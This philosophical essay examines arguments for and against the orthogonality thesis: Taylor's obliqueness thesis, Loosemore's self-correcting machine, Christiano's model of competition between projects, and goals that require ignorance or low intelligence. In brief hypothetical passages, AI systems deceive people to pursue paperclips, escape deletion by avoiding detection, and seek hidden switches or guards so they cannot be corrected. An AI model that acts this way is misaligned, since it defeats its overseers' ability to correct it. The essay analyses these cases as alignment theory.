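This argument is convincing against an agent that works out the full consequences of everything, but it only shows that an agent needs *some* way of ignoring most of the world. A paperclip maximiser needs a sense of what matters for paperclips, which is different from a sense of what matters to people. Heylighen himself explains that evolution gave animals rough substitutes for calculating consequences. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, without working out its chances of survival. An agent with a strange goal could rely on rough substitutes too. A language model that has learned what people value may use that knowledge to work out what is relevant, but that doesn't mean the same values govern what it does.

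### Minds that change as they learn

The anarchist writer William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, argues that a mind has to hold its values loosely to be good at science. He reasons as follows:

- A mind that does pioneering science will sometimes have to replace its picture of what exists, and then work out what its values mean in the new picture.
- Humans usually survive this because they don't have one fixed set of values. A brain contains many partial perspectives, which deal with the news in different ways and then merge, and the merging shifts the person's values.
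- If no other kind of mind could survive it, then any mind capable of such science must be open to changes in its values.

Gillis says that an AI that suddenly grew very powerful would need to do pioneering science, such as solving protein folding or modeling human minds. He concludes that we can broadly rule out an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, because an AI that stayed rigidly devoted to paperclips could not understand people well enough to defeat them, and its goal would have changed before it learned enough to be dangerous. He admits that the new goal might be weirdly alien and that huge classes of dangerous AI remain possible.

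The argument's weak point is its assumption that no other kind of mind could survive. The human example shows that loosely held values can survive a scientific revolution, but firmly held ones might survive one too. Researchers such as Peter de Blanc have proposed ways to carry a goal over into a new picture of the world, and Gillis does not show that every such method must fail. An agent might also leave some of the science to tools. Since Gillis wrote, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has become very good at predicting protein shapes, and a paperclip maximiser could presumably use such a tool without rethinking its goals.

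In a 2020 journal article, Totschnig defends the milder claim that an AI with a general understanding of the world, including itself, may very well change its final goal as it develops. Defenders of the thesis can accept this, since they need only claim that some such AI would keep its final goal.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to say exactly how far the dependence goes. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects two extremes. One is the "diagonality thesis", that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. The other is Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. She takes it to imply that a program for an agent is about as long as a program for its intelligence and a specification of its goal put together:

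$$\text{length(agent)} \approx \text{length(intelligence)} + \text{length(goal)} + \text{constant}$$

Taylor thinks this is wrong because a goal can reuse parts of the machinery the agent thinks with. If a mind already understands the world through certain algebraic structures, making it value those structures takes little extra code. Some combinations of intelligence and goals are therefore simpler than others, and she expects the simpler ones to be more common.

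Taylor's own thesis is that both extremes are false, and that agents don't tend to divide neatly into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that every highly intelligent agent would come to share. Some parts of an agent are "oblique", meaning that they change as it thinks more but don't become the same in every agent. This doesn't rule out strange goals, and in the comments on her essay Taylor says that entities like paperclip maximisers seem possible. She thinks several of her arguments also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's weak form of the orthogonality thesis, but the obliqueness thesis itself denies only the strong form.

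One of her arguments is that values change as intelligence grows because agents come under pressure to be consistent. Simple agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, while highly intelligent ones are pushed to act as if they were maximising a single utility function, partly because agents with circular preferences lose money. That seems right, but the pressure is only on the form of the preferences, so an agent that makes its preferences consistent could still end up wanting paperclips or staples.

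Another argument is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. An agent that follows standard decision theory picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the world being in state $w$, $r(a,w)$ is the outcome of doing $a$ in that state, and $U$ is how much the agent values the outcome. If we double the weight of some states and halve the value of every outcome in them, the ranking of the actions stays the same.

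Suppose Ann thinks that rain is as likely as not. If it rains, having an umbrella is worth 8 to her and not having one is worth 0. If it stays dry, the values are 6 and 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected value of 7, and leaving it has an expected value of 5. Ben thinks that rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but he cares half as much about what happens in the rain, so his values there are 4 and 0. His expected values are about 4.7 and 3.3, which are in the same ratio as Ann's, so he also takes the umbrella. An observer could not tell from this choice which of them thinks rain is more likely and which cares more about what happens if it rains.

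Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor infers that it probably affects values too. She regards this argument as weaker than the one about consistency, because someone could reply that only some beliefs change with intelligence and that values resemble the beliefs that don't.

She doubts that anyone can separate beliefs in that way. Her evidence is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and the algorithm can settle on any of a range of probabilities for them, which counts against diagonality. But it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, and their probabilities still shift as the algorithm makes them consistent with others. If we added symbols for the agent's values to such a system, its interpretation of them would shift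 too. So the algorithm has no obvious part that we could label "values" and expect to stay fixed.

Taylor also argues that people who think more about ethics notice that cases they had treated differently are alike, and adjust their values to match. This is hard to describe as just learning new facts about how to satisfy the old values. She accepts Yudkowsky's point that people could make paperclips for aliens who paid them, but notes that he has replaced a desire for paperclips with a *belief* about payment. More intelligent people would revise their beliefs about which aliens pay.

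Taylor calls intelligence and values oblique and guesses that they are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, though she says it is unclear what question this guess answers. She compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, where one has to plot a course that allows for the current rather than ignore it or drift with it.

One commenter suspected that the angle was more like 60 degrees, and argued that the weak thesis survives. In the commenter's view, some path of learning should be able to lead an arbitrarily intelligent agent to any coherent set of values that fits the real world. Only one of Taylor's arguments seemed to the commenter to contradict this. It concerns "optimization daemons", processes inside an agent that turn out to be better designed than the agent and take it over. The commenter was confident that an agent could have something like an immune system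 against them, but gave no design for one.

Another commenter asked why an agent's goals should have to be computationally tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that this was Yudkowsky's framing and perhaps too narrow. She believes, for example, that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. This is a real dependence, but Bostrom had already admitted it when he said that simple minds can't hold complex goals.

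A third commenter pointed out that if superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, it still matters which values they end up with. Taylor replied that it matters less than before, because people have less influence over the result, and whatever they do influence will be a translation of their values rather than the values themselves.

Taylor makes a good case that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that completely separating goals from intelligence, which it places at one end of a trade-off between generality and specialisation, would take prohibitive resources. If separation takes a lot of resources, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend, but the weak form can still hold as long as somebody could supply them.

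### What a wider dependence would have to change

In his paper on challenges to Bostrom's framework, Häggström examined four criticisms: self-referential contradictions, Tegmark's challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged them "far from conclusive", but thought they called for caution and humility in predicting what a superintelligent AI would want. The later arguments by Müller and Cannon, and by Taylor, don't seem to change this conclusion.

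In his reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström draws on a suggestion from Armstrong to compare the positions. He treats an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could rest almost anywhere. If every superintelligence would discover and obey the same objective morality, there is only one resting place. There might also be none, or an intermediate number, in which case designers would need to find out which resting places are good and start the AI close enough to one of them.

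A critic therefore has to show that growing intelligence makes some goals unstable, not just that it changes how the agent would describe its goal. Someone who wants a glass of water and then learns that water is H<sub>2</sub>O can describe what they want in a new way, but they will still drink from the same glass. Ann and Ben have different beliefs and values, yet both take the umbrella. They will keep making the same choices after hearing the same forecast if both update their probabilities in the standard way.

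To make a difference, these critics would need to identify a final goal that an agent could have at first but would stop pursuing as it became more intelligent, whatever its design, or at least in any design that people are likely to build. Gillis comes closest, because he predicts that a paperclip maximiser that became a great scientist would stop making paperclips. To establish that, he would have to show that no mind with a firm goal can do great science, but so far his only example is humans, who don't have firm goals to begin with.

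## Two opposed views of which goals intelligence removes

If high intelligence does rule out many final goals, whether that is good news depends on which ones. Some people expect the harmful goals to go, because a clever enough machine would see what was wrong with them. Others fear that the human-friendly goals will go, because caring about people may put a machine at a disadvantage against its rivals.

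### An argument from predicting people

Bostrom allowed that moral beliefs might motivate whoever holds them, but replied that an agent could plan superbly without fully grasping moral facts. Someone who holds the reassuring view could answer that an agent whose plans affect people can't do without them:

- There are objective moral truths, and they motivate anyone who grasps them.
- People's behaviour depends so much on these truths that nobody can predict it accurately without grasping them.
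- An agent whose goal affects people can't plan well unless it can predict what they will do.

People would try very hard to stop a superintelligence from turning everyone into paperclips. The superintelligence would have to predict their resistance, so it would learn their morals, and then it would have to drop the plan because of those morals.

The claim about planning is fairly easy to accept, though it has exceptions. A plan might have effects that nobody notices until it is too late, or the agent might be so powerful that nothing people do matters. A defender can reply that hiding a large plan from people also requires understanding them, and that no machine will start out all-powerful while people still run the world. But if people first hand over the running of the world to simpler machines, a superintelligence that arrives later might only have to predict those machines.

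The claim about prediction is much weaker. To predict people, an agent needs to know what they *believe* about morality, which is different from knowing what is true. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community forbids, and predict who will refuse dinner, without feeling that anything is wrong with the food. If there are moral truths, people have often been mistaken about them, so a good predictor has to account for their mistakes. Anyone predicting how an eighteenth-century slave trader would treat his captives needs to know that he thought slavery was acceptable.

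A defender could say, probably rightly, that a list of people's opinions is no help in a new situation, where the agent would have to follow their moral reasoning for itself. But the agent could follow that reasoning without adopting their goals, just as a detective can work out where a thief would hide the money without wanting to steal it. Arbital describes a paperclip maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness, but uses this knowledge only to make more paperclips.

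So the argument relies on two meanings of "grasp". If grasping a moral truth includes being moved by it, then an agent can predict people without grasping any moral truths. If it only means knowing enough to predict people, then it is doubtful that everyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated by it.

Arbital calls the view that what is right must motivate every mind that knows it "universalist moral internalism". It distinguishes this from what philosophers usually mean by moral internalism, which is roughly that anyone who judges an act to be right must be at least slightly motivated to do it. A commenter on the page pointed out that the usual view is compatible with orthogonality, although anyone who accepts both has to give up objective moral truth. Hume may have held the usual view.

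Human behaviour also counts against the idea that moral knowledge always motivates strongly. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* mentions intelligent people who pursue goals that they know to be arbitrary, harmful or even unpleasant. A person with a drug addiction may plan cleverly how to get more drugs, and the post suggests that greater intelligence would probably just improve the planning. One could reply that people are weak-willed and that a superintelligence would not be, but a paperclip maximiser that ignores morality isn't weak-willed either, since it is doing exactly what it wants to do.

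### Would a better reasoner find better goals?

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues from moral truth, without mentioning prediction, that a machine that reasoned brilliantly about everything else would reason brilliantly about morality too. To take over the world, the machine would need to know calculus, and it would surely know that there can't be married bachelors. Nobody discovers such truths by observation, so a machine that could work them out should also be able to work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks people have already done something similar, since evolution shaped them to breed and they used their general ability to reason to discover morality.

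The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it odd that a paperclip maximiser would master moral philosophy to deceive people, yet never use that knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial. Bentham's Bulldog is also cautious, giving moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis nearly 50%.

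The philosopher Richard Chappell, who is sympathetic to moral realism, replied by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality, which is roughly intelligence, involves things like weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence. Substantive rationality, which is closer to wisdom, means responding correctly to reasons. Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays could be perfectly rational in the procedural sense and still want something crazy.

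Chappell compared the space of possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many clusters, each a coherent set of views. Reasoning makes a thinker's beliefs more coherent and so moves them towards some cluster, but nothing distinguishes the cluster that contains the truth from the others. A thinker might never reach it from most starting points. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp deep new truths.

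Even if that is so, the comparison with calculus fails for motivation. A machine that wants paperclips has a reason to get calculus right, because otherwise its factories won't work. Getting morality wrong won't reduce its output of paperclips unless people react badly, and to foresee that it only needs to know what people think. The comparison makes it plausible that a superintelligence *could* discover moral truths, if there are any, but doesn't show that it would have a reason to act on them.

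It is also unclear how reassuring the conclusion would be. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if the machine discovered that it ought to kill everyone, people should be killed. Moral insight would remove the goals that are bad by the true moral standard, and the goal of keeping humans alive might be one of them.

### Loosemore's machine that corrects itself

A machine might also find fault with a disastrous goal by noticing that its own design makes no sense. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a superintelligent machine whose programmers told it to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, dopamine being a brain chemical involved in pleasure. When the programmers protest that this isn't what they meant, the machine carries on.

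Loosemore thinks such a machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a really intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything. So it would know its reasoning was fallible while behaving as if it weren't, and he argues that no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction.

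He expects the machine to redesign itself so that it weighs many weak considerations together, as he thinks human brains do. It would also securely include "checking code", which compares its plans with what the programmers say they intended. He concludes that even the worst-designed machine of this kind would never become dangerous. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, says only that the redesigned machine would "probably" be safer.

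Whether there is a contradiction depends on the machine's goal. If its goal is to do what the programmers meant, their protest is excellent evidence that the drip is a mistake, and Loosemore is right that ignoring it would be unintelligent. But suppose the programmers tried to give it that goal and accidentally gave it the goal of maximising dopamine. It can then learn from their protest that they wanted something else. It can understand their intention perfectly and admit that its own reasoning is fallible without finding any contradiction, though the admission might lead it to double-check the dose.

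People are in a similar position with evolution. Someone may learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and keep using contraception. They can do this without misunderstanding the biology or contradicting themselves, because they don't share the "aim" that shaped the desire.

Loosemore's point about the checking code is better. Yudkowsky had called such code an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire them before asking. He thinks Yudkowsky is assuming that efficiency outranks everything else, when designers could easily give it a lower priority.

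If the designers wrote a rule that covered rewiring, and made the machine care about following it, the machine would presumably ask first. That suggests people could build a safer machine, which defenders of orthogonality already believe, but it doesn't show that intelligence would fix a machine built without the rule. By the time the machine is clever enough to know exactly what its programmers meant, it already has a goal. If it judges proposed changes to itself by that goal, as the better-designed agents in Everitt and colleagues' model do, it will make only the changes that serve the goal.

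### Why Christiano expects bad news

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano says that most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news. The thesis supports Yudkowsky's hope that people could build a nice AI, although people usually cite it as a warning. If some goals are easier than others for a powerful agent to have, there is no particular reason to expect the easier ones to be goals that people like.

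Christiano suggests that systems that just want to reproduce and expand their influence might have a fundamental advantage. He imagines a powerful agent with many internal processes, some of which might become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's overall goal, as cancer cells do in a body. The agent might have to work constantly to keep them in check. An agent that only wanted influence could do less of this work and let competition change its character, but one that wanted people to flourish would have to keep resisting such changes, because it might turn into something that didn't care about people.

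He also suggests that goals about sense data may take fewer resources to pursue than goals about the world. Some useful algorithms may work by maximizing an input such as a reward signal, and an agent might have to devote a constant fraction of its resources to making them serve an outside goal. Arbital attributes to Christiano the idea that an agent may be able to supervise its own retraining properly only for goals that are direct functions of its sense data. For instance, a machine that looks after patients can easily check whether a new component improves the readings on their monitors, but it is much harder to check whether the patients are better off.

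Christiano thinks these may be two descriptions of the same problem, and that complex goals might also require more resources to store and use. He doesn't claim that any of this is likely. He gives the examples mainly to explain why he isn't confident in orthogonality, and says he would doubt it even without them, because nobody understands such systems well enough.

Some people go further and expect competition to remove nearly every goal except power or intelligence. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that didn't waste effort on paperclips would become better at existing than AIs that did, and would eventually displace them. It compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that agents that pursue intelligence itself will eventually win out over those that pursue human morality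 or paperclips.

The obvious reply, known as the strategy-stealing assumption, is that an agent with a different goal can do whatever the power-seeker does and use the power for its own purposes later. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks this assumption may well fail. An agent with good values might refuse to lie or cause suffering, or might have to protect frail human beings. A rival that didn't care what its descendants valued would not have to use resources to keep their values stable.

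The rivals that most worry Carlsmith are agents that want to grow and consume resources for their own sake. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which even a paperclip maximiser wouldn't want. Two agents that both want to use the galaxy can agree not to waste it, but an agent that values the burning itself has no reason to agree. Carlsmith isn't certain that a universe full of such agents would be worthless, since they would still need to be intelligent and might be conscious. One commenter on his talk estimated that leaving them entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

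### How much a small handicap matters

Christiano offered a toy model of how a small loss of efficiency would affect an agent with good values. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies a lot by luck, following a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects fall between half and twice the median. Christiano says that a project 5% less productive than the other, apart from luck, still has about a 48% chance of winning.

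He gives only the result, but it is easy to reproduce if each project's luck is independent. Call the handicapped project A and its rival B. The logarithm of A's productivity minus the logarithm of B's also follows a bell curve. Its mean is ln 0.95, or about −0.051. Each project contributes a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.693, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.980. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

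$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.052) \approx 0.479$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. The handicap hardly matters because luck matters so much more. With the same amount of luck, larger handicaps give these results:

| How much less productive A is | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 48% |
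| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 90% | 1% |

A 5% handicap also matters more when luck plays a smaller part. If the standard deviation is a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, A's chance of winning falls to about 35%. Christiano points out that the handicap also matters more in a long race, because luck averages out. If productivity varies independently over 100 periods and the project with the higher average log productivity wins, A wins about 30% of the time. With 1,000 periods, that falls to about 5%.

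A small handicap also does more harm when there are more rivals. If A is 5% less productive than each of nine rivals, it wins about 8.9% of the time, rather than the 10% it would win if all ten were equal. It has lost about 11% of its equal share, compared with 4% in the two-way race. Among a hundred projects, it loses about 17%. The loss grows because the winner of a crowded race usually has to be exceptionally lucky, and a small handicap makes exceptional results disproportionately rarer.

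A project that is already far ahead, however, loses little. If A would otherwise have a 95% chance of winning, the handicap reduces that chance to about 94.4%. Taking his other views into account, Christiano guessed the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He hoped even a little coordination between projects would avoid it.

Christiano's bigger practical worry, though, was that people would get such figures badly wrong. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. In the model, even a project that is 10% as effective has only about a 1% chance, and one that is 0.0001% as effective has practically none.

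### Cost, competition and evidence

If Christiano is right about the costs, a superintelligence that wants people to flourish is still possible. With no rivals, a 5% handicap would just mean that it achieved somewhat less than it could have. Yudkowsky's weak form of orthogonality would be true and his strong form false. The handicap threatens the goal's survival only if there is competition, either from other agents or from processes inside the agent itself. And people can sometimes change the terms of the competition, by agreeing to slow down or by preventing certain kinds of agent from arising. (Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require some of this, but he is frightened of how much control it might involve.)

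The reassuring view makes a stronger claim, because it is true only if understanding destroys harmful goals even when nothing competes with them. To support it, researchers would have to find that systems with harmful goals tend to abandon them as they become more capable, and rule out that training had rewarded the change or that the systems were only hiding their goals. Bentham's Bulldog mentions that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. That is some evidence that machines can learn what people think about morality, but not much evidence about whether this knowledge would change a machine's goals.

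The most useful evidence for the worrying view would be measurements of how much performance a system loses by having one goal rather than another. Researchers could give the same computing power to two systems, one with a goal about the world and the other with a goal about its sensor readings, and see whether the performance gap shrinks as both get larger. If the gap stayed the same or grew, orthogonality would fail Christiano's strict standard, which would be bad news if the systems with human-friendly goals performed worse.

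Reinforcement learning already offers a hint of such a gap. In a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor, who wrote the obliqueness essay, points out that rewarding an agent only for winning the video game Minecraft fails in practice. Designers do better if they also reward it for activities such as exploring and collecting resources, and she infers that this kind of learning favours some goals over others. But the difficulty may arise because a beginner almost never wins, so it gets hardly any reward to learn from. A system already good at the game might have no trouble pursuing victory for its own sake.

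*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists several findings that would count against its prediction. One is that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets even when their picture of the world changes greatly. Another is that agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence. A commenter thought that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat such agents, as ants have done very well without being clever. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe.

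Selection also doesn't have to favour ruthlessness. *The selfish machine* argues that whether people should fear a superintelligent machine depends on whether it evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Dog breeders, by contrast, have selected for friendliness. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that if AI develops slowly and people delete systems that misbehave, selection could favour friendliness. The commenter assumed that the systems would not be deceptive. If some were, the deletions would also favour those best at not getting caught.

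## Goals that require ignorance or low intelligence

Competition could remove a goal that goes perfectly well with intelligence, just by favouring agents that want something else. Some goals would be in trouble even if the agent had no rivals, because what the agent wants is for its own mind to be limited in some way. There are four kinds:

- Goals about the agent's own level of intelligence, such as "be stupid".
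- Goals not to know some particular fact, such as how a novel ends.
- Goals that prescribe how the agent reasons or what moves it to act, such as helping a stranger with no thought of reward.
- Armstrong's goal of proving the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of oneself, whose target moves as the agent improves.

A goal can refer to the agent's own intelligence and still be compatible with high intelligence. For example, intelligence only helps an agent that wants to be as clever as possible. According to *Superintelligence 9*, Bostrom's later book allows that agents with desires about their own intelligence might change it, which leaves open whether they would raise or lower it.

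### The agent that wants to be stupid

Suppose a brilliant machine can rewrite its own code, and its only goal is to be stupid for as many years as possible. An agent uses its present goal to judge changes to its abilities, just as Häggström's paperclip maximiser uses its present goal to judge changes of goal. If the maximiser considered halving its intelligence, it would work out how many paperclips it would lose, whereas this machine would work out how many stupid years it would gain. Its first step, deciding to make itself stupid, is therefore easy.

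It is less obvious that it should do so today. A stupid machine can't look after itself, and its owners may repair it or sell it for scrap. If there is a 10% chance each year that they do, it can expect 10 stupid years. Now suppose it could first spend 20 years, in no danger, making arrangements that cut the yearly risk to 0.1%. It could then expect 1,000. Whether this is worth the wait depends on how impatient the machine is, which we can represent by how much less it values each year than the one before:

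| Yearly discount | Value of acting at once | Value of preparing for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 74 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Bostrom wrote of an *urgent* desire to be stupid. A machine that has this desire and discounts the future at 10% makes itself stupid at once, but a more patient one has a good reason to stay intelligent for a while.

Before losing its intelligence, a machine that wanted to be stupid would have reason to search for anything that might restore its old abilities, including backups. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a similar search in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In their story, a paperclip maximiser changes its goal to win people's trust, then spends a lot of computing power searching itself for a hidden switch that its earlier self might have left to change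 the goal back. A machine that wanted to be stupid would probably also want a guard, which would have to be about as clever as anyone likely to attempt a repair. The guard could stay brilliant indefinitely, because its goal of keeping the other machine stupid doesn't limit its own intelligence. People who had hoped that the desire to be stupid would make the machine harmless would then have to deal with the guard.

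The machine might even put off the change forever. Bostrom describes an agent that wants just 32 paperclips and keeps checking that it has them, because each check makes it slightly more certain and sacrifices nothing it cares about. The machine that wants to be stupid does lose something by checking, since each year of checking is a year it could have spent being stupid. But if it values all years equally, and one more year of preparation always adds more than a year to the time it can expect to spend being stupid, it will always prefer to wait. It will then stay brilliant and never achieve its goal.

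This also weakens Armstrong's doubt about how such an agent could have become intelligent. A moderately intelligent machine might realise that it isn't clever enough to ensure that it stays stupid for a long time, and improve itself so that it can.

The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself to it, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses this example to illustrate that an agent may prefer less intelligence when the drawbacks of intelligence outweigh its benefits. The larva presumably has no wish to be stupid. Similarly, a machine that reduces its own intelligence doesn't necessarily want to be stupid, since it might just have found reliable experts to consult.

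### Whether it counts as a counterexample

Miller and colleagues call the goal of being stupid Bostrom's "original counterexample", and Häggström calls this class of problem "self-referential contradictions". "Contradiction" seems a little strong, since wanting to be stupid isn't contradictory. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), a podcast interview, treats self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems, which seems right. An agent with an incoherent goal can't work out what would satisfy it, but a machine that wants to be stupid can.

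The machine that makes itself stupid never changes its goal, so Häggström can't dismiss it the way he dismisses some other supposed counterexamples, in which an agent appears to change its goal. For example, the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been simply to make paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

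Whether the machine refutes the orthogonality thesis depends on which version one has in mind. Miller and colleagues distinguish two:

- On the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in *every* environment.
- On the weak version, for more or less any such pair, there is *some* environment in which they are compatible.

Miller and colleagues give counterexamples in which agents change their goals to bargain better or resist blackmail, but they accept that these count only against the strong version of the orthogonality thesis. They added the word "Strong" to the paper's title when they published it in a journal.

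The desire to be stupid also doesn't seem to refute the weak version, because a machine with that desire can stay intelligent if it can't reach its own code or if its owners restore it every morning. The desire refutes the strong version only where the machine is free to act. Miller and colleagues say that the full thesis holds for an AI so powerful that it needn't worry about how others treat it, and that an AI's goal is most likely to change when it has powerful rivals. A machine that wants to be stupid is instead most likely to lose its intelligence when nobody can stop it.

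A commenter on Armstrong's draft thought people were really defending an "Upscalability" thesis, the thesis that if an agent with some goal is possible, then a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible. The desire to be stupid also satisfies this thesis, because however clever a machine with that desire is, a cleverer one could have it too. But the thesis doesn't require the cleverer machine to stay clever for more than a moment.

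### What a fact is worth

An agent that wants to avoid just one fact has a milder problem, and decision theory provides a way to measure it. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. In symbols,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a E[U(a)]$$

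where *e* is what the evidence might turn out to be, *a* is an action, and *E*[*U*(*a*)] is the utility the agent expects from that action. The left side is what it can expect if it looks first, and the right side is what it can expect if it doesn't. The left side can't be smaller because an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done otherwise.

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing. It is zero if nothing the agent could learn would change its choice. When Sherlock Holmes hears that the Earth goes round the Sun, he says he will do his best to forget it, because it makes no difference to his work.

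Bostrom mentions this result in a footnote but warns that it depends on idealisations, such as the assumption that other agents can't see into the agent's mind. If robbers can tell whether a bank clerk knows the combination of the safe, a clerk who doesn't know it is better off, because they have no reason to threaten him. His ignorance is only a means of staying safe, so it is compatible with almost any final goal.

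The other idealisation, that knowledge has no final value, good or bad, is the one that fails for an agent that wants to be ignorant for its own sake. Suppose the agent bets on one of two equally likely states of the world. A correct bet is worth 10 to it and a wrong one 0. Without information, it can expect 5. If it finds out the state first, it always gets 10, so the information is worth 5.

Now suppose that knowing the state reduces the agent's payoff by *c*, just because it doesn't want to know. It gets 10 − *c* if it looks and 5 if it doesn't, so it refuses the information when *c* is greater than 5. The agent has correctly added up everything it cares about, including not knowing, so refusing isn't stupid.

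If *c* is 6, the agent will refuse to look when the prize is 10. But if the prize is 1,000, the information is worth 500, so the agent will look. More intelligent agents can usually find more uses for a fact, so they will more often decide that knowing it is worth losing *c*. They still have the goal, just as someone who buys a train ticket still cares about money. The agent will always choose ignorance only if no prize is big enough to outweigh *c*.

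What the agent counts as knowing also matters. A hint that is right 80% of the time raises its expected winnings from 5 to 8, and one that is right 99% of the time raises them to 9.9. An agent that objects only to being certain can take the 99% hint and gain nearly all the benefit of knowing, but an agent that objects to any change in its beliefs has to refuse both hints.

### People who would rather not know

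People often choose ignorance. *Homo Ignorans* (Hertwig and Engel, 2016) defines deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information. In some of the cases it describes, people use ignorance as a means, as when an examiner marks papers without seeing the names to be fair. People come closer to wanting ignorance for its own sake in other cases, as when someone avoids learning the result of a recorded match to enjoy the suspense.

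Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, asked more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether, hypothetically, they would want to know about various events in their future. 85% to 90% said they would not want to know about bad events, such as the death of a partner, and 40% to 70% said the same about good events.

People at risk of Huntington's disease can choose whether to take a genetic test that shows if they have inherited it. The disease gradually destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age, and has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. In surveys taken before a test existed, most people at risk said they would want one. Creighton and colleagues (2003) counted the tests that Canadian clinics carried out between 1987 and 2000, and estimated that only about 18% of the people at risk had taken one, ranging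 from 12.5% in the Maritime provinces to 20.7% in British Columbia.

Some of the other 82% may have feared what insurers would do with the result, and others may have seen no point in a test for a disease that nobody could treat. We therefore can't conclude that they wanted ignorance for its own sake.

The result would have been useful to many of the people who declined the test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that untested people at risk tended to be too optimistic about their health. They made decisions about things like retirement much as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. So untested people who did have the gene were planning for a life they were unlikely to get. This is a serious loss, but it is limited to one area of life, since declining the test wouldn't make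 someone a worse engineer, for example.

### How far one forbidden fact spreads

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, let researchers publish his genome but asked them to leave out one gene, APOE, because he didn't want to know his inherited risk of Alzheimer's disease. In *On Jim Watson's APOE Status*, Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2009) pointed out that anyone could still make a good guess at the missing gene from the DNA on either side, because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. The managers of the online database then removed about two million letters of DNA around the gene.

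An agent that wants to avoid learning a fact has to avoid whatever implies it, and a better reasoner can draw conclusions from weaker clues. Suppose someone reading a mystery doesn't want to know whether the butler is guilty, but comes across independent clues that are each right 60% of the time. The majority of 11 clues will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 will be right about 98% of the time. A forgetful reader could see all 101 and remain in doubt, while a superintelligence would have to stop reading after the first few.

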